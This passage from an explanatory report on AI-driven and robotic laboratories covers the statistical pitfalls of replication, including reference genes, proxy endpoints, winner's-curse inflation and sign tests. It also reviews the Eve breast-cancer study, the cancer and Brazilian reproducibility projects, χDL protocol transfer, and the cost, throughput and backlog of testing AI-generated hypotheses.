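If ripasudil reduced the reference RNA by a third and left ABCA1 unchanged, *R* would still reach the threshold, at 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. The gene for actin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, is a common reference, but it would be risky here because drugs that block ROCK act on that skeleton. Using several unrelated reference genes, or counting the RNA molecules directly, would guard against this error.

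### When only the proxy changes

An assay can also measure a real change that does not lead to the benefit people care about. A proxy measurement is a cheap or fast measurement used in place of the quantity of interest. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting to save lives.

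The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. It enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned them to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. In the final results for encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats that had served as the proxy.

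Researchers found this by counting deaths. Repeating the proxy measurement, or making it more precise, would not have revealed it. Similarly, even a perfectly measured increase in ABCA1 RNA would not show that the cells make more of the pump, or that the pump moves more lipid out of them. Researchers can test this by measuring the protein directly and by loading cells with labelled cholesterol to see how much leaves. If *R* rises but no extra cholesterol leaves the cells, the narrow claim about gene expression would stand, but the proposed explanation for why ripasudil might help the retina would be in doubt.

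### Why the best of many looks too good

Another error arises when a laboratory tests many candidates and reports the best one. Chance affects each measurement, and the highest reading tends to be one that chance has raised, even if every instrument works perfectly.

The later GPT-5 and Ginkgo plates, with a coefficient of variation of about 17% and four replicates per mixture, give a sense of the size of this effect. The standard error, which is the typical error in the average of the four, is

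17% ÷ √4 = 8.5%

Suppose a laboratory tests 7,809 identical mixtures, or roughly 100 of Ginkgo's plates. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 7,809 averages will typically be about 3.8 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring mixture will therefore appear to be 3.8 × 8.5% ≈ 32% better than average, although it is the same as the others.

| Identical mixtures tested | Typical height of the best, in standard errors | Apparent advantage |
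|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28% |
| 7,809 | 3.8 | 32% |

Most of the inflation is already present with 1,000 mixtures. Going to 7,809 adds only about four percentage points, but the inflation grows in direct proportion to the measurement noise. At the 40% variation Ginkgo first saw, the best of the 7,809 would appear about 76% better.

Real mixtures differ, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than it seems. If their true qualities also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation *τ*, and the standard error is *s*, the best estimate is

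true advantage ≈ observed advantage × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

When *τ* and *s* are both 8.5%, the expected true advantage is half the observed one. The highest-scoring of 7,809 mixtures would typically measure about 46% above average but actually be about 23% above it.

Repeated attempts to reach a target can similarly produce false successes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six for each, and stopped working on a target once its software reported that the target made up most of the sample. Suppose the software wrongly reported success in 5% of failed attempts. If the errors were independent, six failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). If the software instead tended to make the same mistake with every sample of a target, the errors would be concentrated in a few targets.

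### How a fresh retest removes the bias

The remedy is to choose the winner from one set of measurements and estimate its quality from another. The laboratory makes the mixture again, puts it in new wells beside a standard mixture and measures both. Because the new errors did not affect which mixture won, they are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. If all 7,809 mixtures were identical, the retested winner would on average show no advantage over the rest. With four new wells, its average score would fall within about 17% of the true value 95% of the time, and more wells would narrow that range.

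The laboratory has to leave the original reading out of the final estimate. Averaging the inflated 32% with an unbiased retest would still leave an apparent advantage of about 16%. Choosing a winner from the retests also brings back some of the bias. If the laboratory retested the ten best mixtures and reported the highest new result, the winner would look 13% better even if the mixtures were identical. The laboratory therefore has to measure the final choice once more after selecting it.

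Repeating a test with the same materials and assay corrects only for luck, not for a bad stock solution or an artefact like PTC124's. A retest should therefore use freshly prepared materials and, where possible, a different assay.

Ripasudil performed best of the ten drugs in Robin's second round. If all ten had worked equally well, the best would still have looked about 1.5 standard errors better than average by chance. The measurement can still support the claim that ripasudil increases phagocytosis if the effect is large compared with the noise. Showing that it works better than the other nine requires a direct comparison in new samples.

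## Repeating the result in other hands and other laboratories

A retest by the same people helps rule out chance, but not an error in their cells or stock solutions. The claim that ripasudil raises ABCA1 would therefore be more believable if a second team saw the same rise, especially in another laboratory.

### Eve's test of the breast cancer literature

Roper and colleagues used the robot scientist Eve to test claims from the breast cancer literature. Text-mining software searched 12,260 papers and extracted 35,925 statements about drugs changing gene expression. The researchers could not test them all, so they kept only statements that paired a gene that matters in breast cancer with a cancer drug or dietary supplement that was easy to buy, which left 74. One was that curcumin, a compound from turmeric, lowers the expression of CTNNB1, a gene involved in how cells stick together.

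Two teams tested the statements in the same laboratory, months apart, using closely related protocols and the cell lines MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. The robots exposed the cells to the drug at 10 micromolar for 24 hours, broke them open and measured RNA from the gene relative to RNA from a reference gene. People still added some reagents by hand. Eve chose none of the experiments, because the hypotheses came directly from the papers.

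To decide whether a drug had an effect, the researchers used a sign test, which counts how many replicates went up and how many went down. If the drug does nothing, each replicate is equally likely to go either way, as with a coin toss. When *k* of *n* replicates go the same way, the two-sided *p*-value is

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* replicates from *n*. If nine of ten go up, *p* = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.02, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. The test ignores the size of each change, so it can detect a small but consistent effect and is not thrown off by one extreme reading.

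| Verdict | What it required | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change in either direction, for at least one team in at least one cell line | 43 of 74 |
| Reproducible | A change in the direction the paper gave, in the cell line the paper used | 6 |
| Robust (minor) | The paper used MCF7, and the change appeared in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
| Robust (major) | The paper used neither cell line, and the change appeared in at least one of them | 12 |

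The last three rows add up to the 22 results that Roper and colleagues call reproducible or robust. One statement appears in two of those rows, so there are 21 different statements. The word "repeatable" is generous here, since a statement could be called repeatable without anyone obtaining the result twice. The University of Cambridge announced the study as a test of 74 papers, of which fewer than a third were reproducible, but the study tested 74 single statements, some of them from the same paper.

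### How many of the 43 could be chance

With two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four chances to produce a significant result. If a drug has no effect and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive in four tests is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Across 74 statements, that would produce about 14 significant results. Half of these would match the paper's direction, so chance alone would account for about 7 of the 22.

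Those figures assume that every statement had all four tests, but Roper and colleagues do not report how many tests each statement had. They show a dash for most combinations of team and cell line and do not explain whether it means that nobody ran the test or that the test found nothing. With only one test per statement, chance would produce about four significant results, two of them in the right direction.

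Some of the published *p*-values are also too small. For caffeic acid and the gene p53, the value is 0.0439, which is 45/1,024, the probability that exactly eight of ten replicates go up. A *p*-value should also include the more extreme outcomes, nine and ten, and the same outcomes in the other direction, which brings it to 0.109. If the researchers calculated the other values in the same way, a correct two-sided test would reduce the number of repeatable statements from 43 to 36. For the 22, a one-sided test is fair because the papers had already predicted a direction, and only the caffeic acid result narrowly fails it.

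A more serious concern is what the test counted as a replicate. Roper and colleagues pooled data from three repeat experiments and split each reaction mixture between four wells for measurement. Even if three independent experiments all agreed, the two-sided *p*-value would be 0.25, so the test apparently counted several readings from the same cells as separate replicates. Such readings tend to agree even when the cause is a bad batch of cells. The false-positive rate could therefore be well above 5%, and 14 may not be an upper limit.

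For 35 of the 43 repeatable statements, the original paper gave a clear direction of change and Eve's significant results all pointed one way. Eve's result matched the paper's direction in 22 of these and contradicted it in 13. Random guesses would match 17 or 18 times on average, and at least 22 times in about 9% of trials. The published direction was therefore only slightly better than a guess at predicting what would happen in Eve's cells. This is a weaker result than the total of 43 suggests, although many of the papers had used different cells.

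### Where teams and cell lines disagreed

Both teams found significant changes for only two of the 43 statements, and in those cases they agreed on the direction. One team found significant changes for nine statements in total and the other for 36. The small overlap doesn't prove that the teams disagreed, because it is unclear how often both ran the same test.

The first was that SAHA, a cancer drug also called vorinostat, lowers the expression of CCND1, a gene that helps control cell division. Both teams found this decrease in both cell lines, as the original paper had in MCF7. This is the best-supported result in the study.

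The second concerned etoposide, another cancer drug, and p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. The software had extracted a claim that p53 rises, but both teams saw it fall in both cell lines. When people read the paper, they found that it described a splice variant, a different version of the RNA that cells make from the same gene. Eve had consistently measured something else. An AI that takes its hypotheses from the literature could make the same mistake, and repeating the experiment would not reveal it unless someone also checked the source paper.

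Quercetin, a compound found in many plants, was the only drug that significantly changed a gene's expression in opposite directions in the two cell lines. It lowered NFK1B expression in MCF7 and raised it in MDA-MB-231, but the rise again depended on eight replicates out of ten. Other differences between the cell lines made biological sense. Fulvestrant, which works by destroying oestrogen receptors, raised ERBB3 expression in MCF7 but had no detected effect in MDA-MB-231, which lacks those receptors.

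King, who led the study, said in Cambridge's announcement that the most important difference the team found was that "it matters who does the experiment". This is surprising for work done largely by a robot. It suggests that the steps left to people, or changes in the cells and reagents over several months, affected the outcome.

### Why a failure does not refute the paper

For 31 of the 74 statements, Eve found no significant change, and for others it found the opposite of the reported change. Roper and colleagues give several reasons why the original claims might still be right. Cell lines change as laboratories grow them, so MCF7 cells from two laboratories may behave differently. The original protocol may have differed from Eve's, which used one dose and one treatment time for every drug. Some papers had measured protein, which does not always rise and fall with RNA. Eve's result could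 also be wrong.

The test could also miss real effects. Suppose a drug raises a gene's expression, but the measurement is noisy enough that only 80% of replicates show a rise. With ten replicates, a correct two-sided test requires at least nine to agree, which would happen only about 38% of the time.

The six reproducible statements also do not give a success rate for strict repeats. People checked the original papers only for the 43 statements with a significant result, and 19 of those concerned MCF7. A fair rate would also need the number of MCF7 statements among the 31 without a significant result, which nobody counted. Statements about other cells, such as prostate cells, should be left out because a strict repeat requires the same cell line.

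### What happened when people repeated cancer experiments

While Eve ran one standard protocol for every claim, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to follow each original experiment closely, with help from the scientists who had done it. The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

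Missing information was the first obstacle. No paper described any of the 193 experiments well enough for the team to write a full protocol. Even a paper that needed few clarifications might leave out catalogue numbers or how densely the cells were growing. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not reply. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not obtain the data to calculate the size of the original effect.

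Each protocol then went through peer review before the work began, and the journal *eLife* agreed to publish the result whatever it was. Even with approved protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments the laboratories started needed changes, and the laboratories could make all the necessary changes in only 21. In one brain tumour experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could start. The laboratory tried repeatedly, with new cells and advice from the original authors, but could not reach that level and gave up, leaving the original claim untested.

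*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers whose replications the project started but did not finish. The experiments for four of these papers produced no outcomes. An automated laboratory should record such cases separately from failed replications.

The reviewers' comments also show why it helps to agree on the protocol in advance. A laboratory repeating a study of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed substitutes. The reviewers raised no concerns. After the repeat found no significant effect, they suggested that the different cell lines explained the result. They may have been right, but their explanation is a new hypothesis and needs its own experiment.

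*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the 50 completed experiments with the originals. Most experiments measured several effects, so there were 158 comparisons. The figures below cover only effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave numbers for.

| Definition of success | Effects that met it |
|---|---|
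| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| New estimate inside the original 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| Original estimate inside the new 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| New effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) |

If the original estimates had been accurate, about 87% of the repeats should have been significant in the same direction, given their sample sizes, but the actual share was half that. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. One would expect effects to shrink if journals mostly publish results that chance has inflated, just as the best of many mixtures looks better than it is.

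The direction of the effects replicated better than their size. Seven of the 97 effects were significant in the opposite direction to the original, or one in seven of those that reached significance. In Eve's study, the corresponding figure was 13 of 35. The two projects chose their claims differently, so the comparison is rough, but matching the original cells and methods probably made reversals less common.

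### Three laboratories for each experiment in Brazil

The cancer project usually had only one new result to compare with each original, so when the two differed, it was hard to tell which was atypical. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative assigned each experiment to three laboratories. The eLife interview *Reproducibility* describes how the initiative's coordinators chose 60 experiments from Brazilian papers, 20 for each of three common methods: a test of how many cells in a dish are alive, a measurement of RNA, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents.

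The laboratories did not know the original results or who had obtained them. Each received a draft protocol based on the paper and, without consulting the other two, filled in the details the paper left out. The project therefore tested three slightly different versions of each experiment. This is a realistic measure of what a reader can do with a published paper, and a stricter one than that of the cancer project, which asked the original authors for help.

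The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned repeats, covering 56 experiments. A committee that could not see the results then excluded 53 repeats for problems such as departures from the protocol, leaving 90 repeats of 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the definition of success. The 20% figure counts only experiments whose combined repeats showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The range was 15% to 45% in the first version of the analysis, before the coordinators found and corrected errors in how they had compiled the data.

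A common reason for excluding a repeat was that the laboratory had counted the wrong thing as an independent sample, a problem that may also affect Eve's sign tests. In cell experiments, the coordinators wanted each sample to come from a separate passage (a fresh round of growing the cells), but many laboratories counted something else.

In the RNA experiments, which are the closest to a test of ABCA1, the typical coefficient of variation was almost four times as high in the repeats as in the original papers. The new laboratories may have been less skilled, or the original papers may have understated their noise. Either way, some repeats were too noisy to detect the original effect. But noise does not explain all the failures, because success rates were still between 26% and 38% when the coordinators kept only experiments with enough statistical power.

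Results also varied widely among the three laboratories, even though none had a reason to prefer any outcome. The coordinators told eLife that technical difficulty was probably part of the cause. They would now let each laboratory run a pilot before fixing its protocol. They would also assign five or six laboratories to each experiment, because so many repeats were never completed. One reviewer for eLife objected that testing a single experiment from each article does little to settle open questions in any particular field. This objection is fair, since many of the chosen experiments were not central to their papers' conclusions.

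### What a second positive result is worth

*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine used to select treatments for clinical trials. As with a medical test, the meaning of a positive result depends on what proportion of the candidate treatments are effective.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses and 10% of them are true. An experiment with 80% power detects 80 of the 100 true ones. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also gives positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 125 positive results, 80 (64%) are correct.

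If a second laboratory repeats all 125 with the same power and error rate, it confirms 64 of the 80 true hypotheses. It also confirms only about two of the 45 false ones if its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, so 97% of the confirmed results are right.

The errors may not be independent. Both laboratories might use the same faulty batch of a drug, or an assay that the drug distorts, as PTC124 distorted firefly luciferase assays. If half of the 45 false positives pass again for reasons like these, the confirmed results include 64 true hypotheses and about 22 false ones, so only 74% are right.

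| Evidence | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Confirmed by an independent repeat | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| Confirmed, but half of the false positives share a flaw | 64 | 22.5 | 74% |
| Positive at first, then failed an independent repeat | 16 | 42.75 | 27% |

In the last row, a failed repeat lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true from 64% to 27%. That is still higher than the 10% it started with, so a failed repeat does not refute the claim. A third test would often be worthwhile.

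Which third test to run depends on where the remaining errors come from. If a third laboratory repeats the experiment with the same flaw, it again misses a fifth of the true hypotheses, leaving 51, while the 22 or so false ones that passed because of the flaw all pass again, so the share that are true drops to about 69%. If the third laboratory instead uses a different assay without the flaw, almost all of those 22 fail and the share rises to about 98%. Errington and colleagues warn more generally that a shared design flaw could invalidate an experiment and every repeat of it.

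The starting figures and the rule for counting successes also matter. If 30% of the AI's hypotheses were true, the first positive result would already be right 87% of the time. With the original figures, if the laboratory ran four tests of each hypothesis and counted any positive as a success, as Eve's "repeatable" label allows, about 167 false hypotheses would pass. Even if all 100 true ones passed too, a positive result would be right only 37% of the time.

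### One protocol on different machines

Many of the failures in the human projects began with incomplete written methods. A robot needs every volume and waiting time before it can start, so a protocol written as code should require less guesswork.

Chemists in Glasgow and Vancouver tried this with χDL, a programming language for chemical procedures. As Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, a χDL file lists steps such as adding a reagent or heating a mixture, and is about 50 lines long for a typical reaction. Separate software turns each step into commands for the local equipment, so one laboratory might add a liquid with a syringe and another with a pump.

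The clearest test was the synthesis of a boronic ester, a building block for larger molecules. Chemists in Vancouver developed the code and obtained a yield of 59%. Chemists in Glasgow ran it without changing the reaction conditions and also obtained 59% on their first attempt. The Glasgow chemists then noticed in the code that the drying step was wasting material. They replaced a flask with a cartridge, which raised the yield to 71%, and the Vancouver chemists got 72% with the new version. In a written method, chemists would probably have reported only that they dried the liquid with sodium sulphate, which would have hidden the problem.

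A second building block went the other way, from Glasgow (78%) to Vancouver (72%). Repeated runs at both sites would show whether the gap of six percentage points is noise or a real difference between the laboratories.

Another synthesis gave less consistent results. The Vancouver laboratory made an intermediate compound with a yield of 45% and converted 82% of it into the final product. The Glasgow laboratory combined the scripts and automated the last crystallization, and its yields were 88% for the intermediate and 47% for the final step. Multiplying the two yields gives similar overall figures, 37% for Vancouver and 41% for Glasgow, but a chemist who compared either step alone would have concluded that the result had not been reproduced. Rauschen and colleagues attribute the differences to how each laboratory crystallized the product. A person can add just enough solvent to dissolve a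 solid, whereas this version of χDL needed a fixed volume.

The same language also controlled a pipetting robot and a robot arm, which are built quite differently from the machines it was designed for. This shows that the code can run on different equipment, but not that the results will agree. Canty and Abolhasani (2024), in *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions*, warn against confusing the two. A general instruction is easy to transfer because it leaves out details of the hardware, but one of those details may affect the result. In their example, a reaction's yield is much the same in reactors of different sizes and materials but changes if the reactor is sealed. Code that specified only "a reactor" would run in every laboratory but produce different yields depending on whether the reactor was sealed.

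In the ABCA1 experiment, an instruction to wash the cells could cause this kind of trouble. One machine might remove the liquid gently and another might suck some of the cells off the plate, but both would report the cells as washed. According to Canty and Abolhasani, properly measuring reproducibility requires a collaborator with similar equipment, although one laboratory can estimate it by running replicates between unrelated experiments.

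Rauschen and colleagues say that repeating a process from χDL is much easier than from a written or spoken description. Their successful transfers make this plausible but do not measure how much easier it is. Measuring that would take a trial in which some laboratories receive code and others receive prose for the same experiment, and neither group knows the expected result. In the χDL work, the receiving laboratory checks its product against the sender's data. This is reasonable for a chemical whose identity an instrument can confirm, but in an experiment that estimates the size of an effect, knowing the expected result could influence which readings people discard.

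Cells are also harder to standardise than chemicals. Chemists can check a solvent's purity before they start, and still have to when they use χDL, but no equally simple check shows whether two flasks of MCF7 cells will respond alike. Eve's study does not show how well code would transfer between sites in biology, because both teams used the same laboratory.

The arithmetic above also points to a drawback of shared code, since two laboratories that run the same file will both carry out any mistake in it. If GPT-5's faulty conversion from nanolitres to microlitres had gone to a second cloud laboratory, both would have filled the wells with the same useless mixture and their results would have matched. So although shared code reduces the number of true results that fail because of a missing detail, it can also let more false results pass twice.

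### Planning a repeat of the ABCA1 experiment

It would make sense to use both kinds of repeat for ripasudil and ABCA1. A second laboratory would first run the original code with its own cells and with ripasudil from another supplier. It would test the assay on Y-27632 before finalising the protocol, because the human projects often found that an untested protocol needed changes. Whoever analyses the data would not know which wells contained the drug.

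The second laboratory should base its number of wells on the effect that the claim requires, because the size of the first result may be inflated. Even if the first laboratory saw ABCA1 double, the second should plan to detect the required 1.5-fold rise. That is half the increase, so at the same level of noise, detecting it takes about four times as many wells as detecting a doubling.

Another team would then write its own protocol from the claim, without seeing the code, and measure ABCA1 by a different method, such as counting RNA molecules directly. A rise in ABCA1 would be stronger evidence than a third run of the original file, but failure to find a rise would be harder to interpret because more would have changed.

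If the two laboratories that ran the same code get different results even though Y-27632 worked in both, they can exchange materials. The second laboratory tests the first one's cells with its own ripasudil, and then its own cells with the first one's ripasudil. If ABCA1 rises only in the first laboratory's cells, the effect may be real but limited to that stock of cells. If it rises only with the first laboratory's ripasudil, the next step is to analyze the contents of that ripasudil sample.

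## Working out what a verdict costs and how long it takes

Repeating the ABCA1 experiment in other laboratories makes the verdict more reliable, but it also costs more and takes longer. A laboratory with a long list of AI-generated hypotheses needs estimates of the cost and time before it can decide how many to test.

### Cost per settled claim

The price of one run understates the cost of a verdict, because some runs fail, most claims need a repeat, and some never get a clear answer. A fairer measure is

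*K* = [*E* + *n*(*r* + *m* + *l*)] / *S*

Here *E* is the share of the equipment's purchase price charged to this work, and *n* is the number of runs, including failed runs and repeats. Each run costs *r* for reagents (including those for control wells), *m* for machine time (power and servicing) and *l* for labour. *S* is the number of claims the evidence settles, for or against. Inconclusive results add to the cost but not to *S*. A cloud laboratory's customer pays a fee in place of *E*, *m* and part of *l*.

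Suppose a laboratory wants to settle ten claims like the one about ABCA1, with one run and one repeat for each. If a fifth of runs fail their checks, it needs 25 runs to get 20 valid ones. Each run costs an illustrative $3,000, made up of $500 for reagents, $1,000 for machine time and $1,500 for labour. The 25 runs therefore cost $75,000, and a $15,000 share of the equipment brings the total to $90,000. If the laboratory reaches a verdict on eight of the ten claims, each verdict costs $11,250, almost four times the cost of a run.

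Reagents can be a small part of the cost. The benchmark recipe that GPT-5 was used to improve on cost $1,676 per litre. At that price, a 20-microlitre well costs about 3 cents, and the nearly 150,000 wells in the Ginkgo work would have used about $5,000 of ingredients. The staff who prepared stocks, loaded machines and retested recipes by hand almost certainly cost far more.

Noise also raises the cost, because the number of replicates needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the coefficient of variation. When Ginkgo's staff reduced the coefficient from about 40% to 17%, they cut the number of wells needed by a factor of about 5.5.

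### What replications and laboratories have cost

The best figures for a full replication come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Errington and colleagues put the final cost at about $53,000 per experiment. If that is total spending divided by the 50 experiments completed, the project spent about $2.65 million. The cost of a verdict depends on what counts as a claim.

| Unit | Number | Cost of each |
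|---|---|---|
| Effect measured | 158 | $17,000 |
| Experiment completed | 50 | $53,000 |
| Paper with a completed experiment | 23 | $115,000 |

Errington and colleagues consider $53,000 modest beside what later research can waste on a finding that does not hold up. The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, in which 36% of first positive results were false, gives a rough test of this. A repeat that exposes 95% of the false ones would pay for itself if each positive result otherwise led to more than

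$53,000 / (0.36 × 0.95) ≈ $155,000

of follow-up work. This leaves out the value lost when a repeat wrongly fails a true claim, which would happen to one true claim in five. Many drug programmes spend far more than $155,000 on a promising target, but a claim that nobody plans to build on may not justify a repeat at this price.

Checks on a computer cost much less. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), AI agents tried to rebuild biological AI tools, such as the protein-design program ProteinMPNN. The 72 attempts cost an average of $21 each, about half for the language model and half for computing time. Roughly 2,500 such attempts would cost as much as one of the cancer project's experiments, though not every attempt succeeds.

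Equipment prices vary widely. *University of Chicago Unveils Midwest’s First Autonomous Lab* puts the cost of a prototype for thin-film experiments at under $100,000. The university and Argonne National Laboratory are planning a much larger cloud laboratory, the Polymer Laboratory for AI, Robotics, Informatics, and Standards (PoLARIS), with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. Its five laboratories will run experiments for researchers across the United States (Dailing, *Remotely operated, robotic lab receives $20 million National Science Foundation grant*) and will have more than 20 stations in total (UChicago News, *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*).

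According to Globus, a research computing service whose software will help run the laboratory, the team expects to run up to 300 experiments a day at full scale. The team aims to run fully autonomous experiments within 18 months and to open the service to outside users by the end of the second year. These are plans, and nobody has yet measured the laboratory's performance. The laboratory is one of 20 projects in a $380 million government programme announced in July 2026, so the average award is $19 million.

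*E* depends heavily on how many experiments a laboratory runs. If the $20 million paid for five years of capacity and PoLARIS ran 300 experiments every day, the grant would come to about $37 per experiment. At 30 a day, it would come to $365. Testing a claim may take dozens of such experiments, including controls and replicates.

### Throughput and rounds

Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. A round is one pass through the closed loop, from choosing experiments to learning from their results. A laboratory that tests thousands of samples in each batch can have high throughput but complete few rounds. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats three quantities as separate targets: throughput, information per experiment, and how efficiently the laboratory turns data into knowledge.

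Ginkgo's machines tested about 160 mixtures a day on average, but GPT-5 completed only six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues describe a lot of other work during and between the rounds.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff changed reagent stocks and tested them by hand |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 ranked its ideas for new reagents; staff bought those on sale |
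| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff changed the DNA and improved how they made the lysate |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained internet access and analysis software; staff retested the best recipes in larger wells and tubes |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The team changed how it scored designs |

The reaction took 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, incubation for six rounds would have taken five days out of about 180. Even with five successive batches per round, it would have taken only 25 days. The work in the last column, along with waiting for machines when the laboratory was busy, more likely explains most of the delay. People also had to choose the problem, which R&D World reports took considerable brainstorming between the two companies.

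OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove that bottleneck. The Ginkgo work supports the first claim better than the second. A laboratory that started a new round every two days could have run about 90 rounds in the same six months, with five or six plates in each, but it would have needed its reagents, DNA and lysate ready from the start.

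PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, can run many rounds of experiments because each one is quick. It makes nanoplatelets, light-emitting crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. Each recipe becomes a droplet flowing through a tube, where instruments measure the light it emits. Software then adjusts the ingredients, temperature and reaction time for the next round. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes work published in May 2026, in which the laboratory ran 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign.

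That is one experiment every six minutes, or 240 a day, which is not much higher than Ginkgo's throughput. But if each droplet informed the next, the software could adjust its experiments 119 times in one night, whereas GPT-5 could do so five times in six months. People built the laboratory, chose the starting chemicals and set the goal, and the 12 hours do not include that work. A biology laboratory has to test many samples at once and accept fewer rounds, because 120 reactions of 20 hours each would take 100 days if run one after another.

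### The limit on speeding up a cycle

Speeding up one part of a cycle leaves the other parts as slow as before. If that part takes a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If thinking takes half of a cycle, making it ten times faster speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1.8. Removing it only doubles the pace, because the experiment still takes the same time.

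*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) gives measured times for a simple case, in which a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour. The best run lasted 8 hours 12 minutes without human help. Mixing took 5 hours 10 minutes, and moving samples between machines took the other 3 hours 2 minutes. The run would have been about 1.6 times faster with instant transfers, or about 1.5 times faster if mixing had been twice as fast.

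In the cancer project, work outside the laboratory took more time than the experiments. Errington and colleagues report the average length of each stage.

| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication and writing the protocol | 30 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Doing the experiments | 90 |
| Analysing the data and writing up | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |
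| Total | 197 |

If robots had done the experiments instantly, the process would still have taken 107 weeks, making it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI had also made the writing and analysis instant, 53 weeks of preparation and peer review would have remained, making the process 3.7 times as fast. These figures are rough because fewer papers reached the later stages. A company checking its own hypotheses could skip the journal reviews, but it would lose the reviewers' criticism of its protocol.

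AI can already draft some lab protocols quickly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether language models can plan molecular cloning, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and copy them in cells. Across several settings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the median time to develop a protocol ranged from about one to 14 minutes, and the average cost from $0.12 to $2.08. If an ABCA1 test took three days at the bench, 14 minutes would be only 0.3% of that time, so a faster model would make no practical difference. A more accurate model would help, because GPT-6 Astra passed only about 31% of the tasks at its highest setting, and each bad protocol that reaches the bench wastes a run.

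The formula gives a limit on the time saved in each round, but an AI can also reduce the number of rounds. If better choices let a laboratory reach a verdict in three rounds instead of six, the verdict takes half as long even if no step becomes faster.

### When hypotheses arrive faster than tests finish

Suppose an AI system proposes 20 worthwhile hypotheses a week and a laboratory settles four. The backlog grows by 16 a week, to 832 after a year. If the laboratory tests them in order of arrival, the newest will wait four years. Doubling the laboratory's capacity would reduce the backlog after a year to 624 and the wait to a year and a half, but both would keep growing. They will stop growing only if the laboratory settles hypotheses as fast as they arrive or declines to test most of them.

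This gap could easily be larger. One copy of GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting could attempt about 1,300 cloning protocols a day for about $750. If a fifth were sound, that would still be about 260 a day. The system Hakken produced almost 3,000 hypotheses, and a laboratory that settles one a week would need more than 50 years to get through them.

A queue can also form inside the laboratory. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes LIBRIS, a device that makes lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry drugs or RNA into cells. It can produce 1,000 to 1,200 formulations an hour, but its developers validated it on a library of 96, which it could make in about five minutes. A laboratory that then has to test each formulation on cells would gain little from making them faster.

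Waits can be long even when a laboratory has enough capacity on average. Suppose hypotheses arrive at random at an average rate of *a* a week, and the laboratory tests them one at a time, at an average rate of *c* a week, with test lengths that also vary at random. Under the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to result is

*W* = 1 / (*c* − *a*) weeks

If a laboratory can run four tests a week, the average time from receiving a hypothesis to getting a result is half a week when two hypotheses arrive each week, two and a half weeks when 3.6 arrive, and ten weeks when 3.9 arrive. Keeping the machines busy lowers the equipment cost of each experiment but makes users wait longer. A laboratory may need separate machines to do routine screening cheaply and to run the next step of a closed loop promptly.

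### Choosing what to test on a limited budget

When a laboratory cannot test everything, it should start with the experiments that offer the most for their cost. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses this as a score for each possible experiment:

score = expected benefit + *η* × information − *λ* × cost − *κ* × risk

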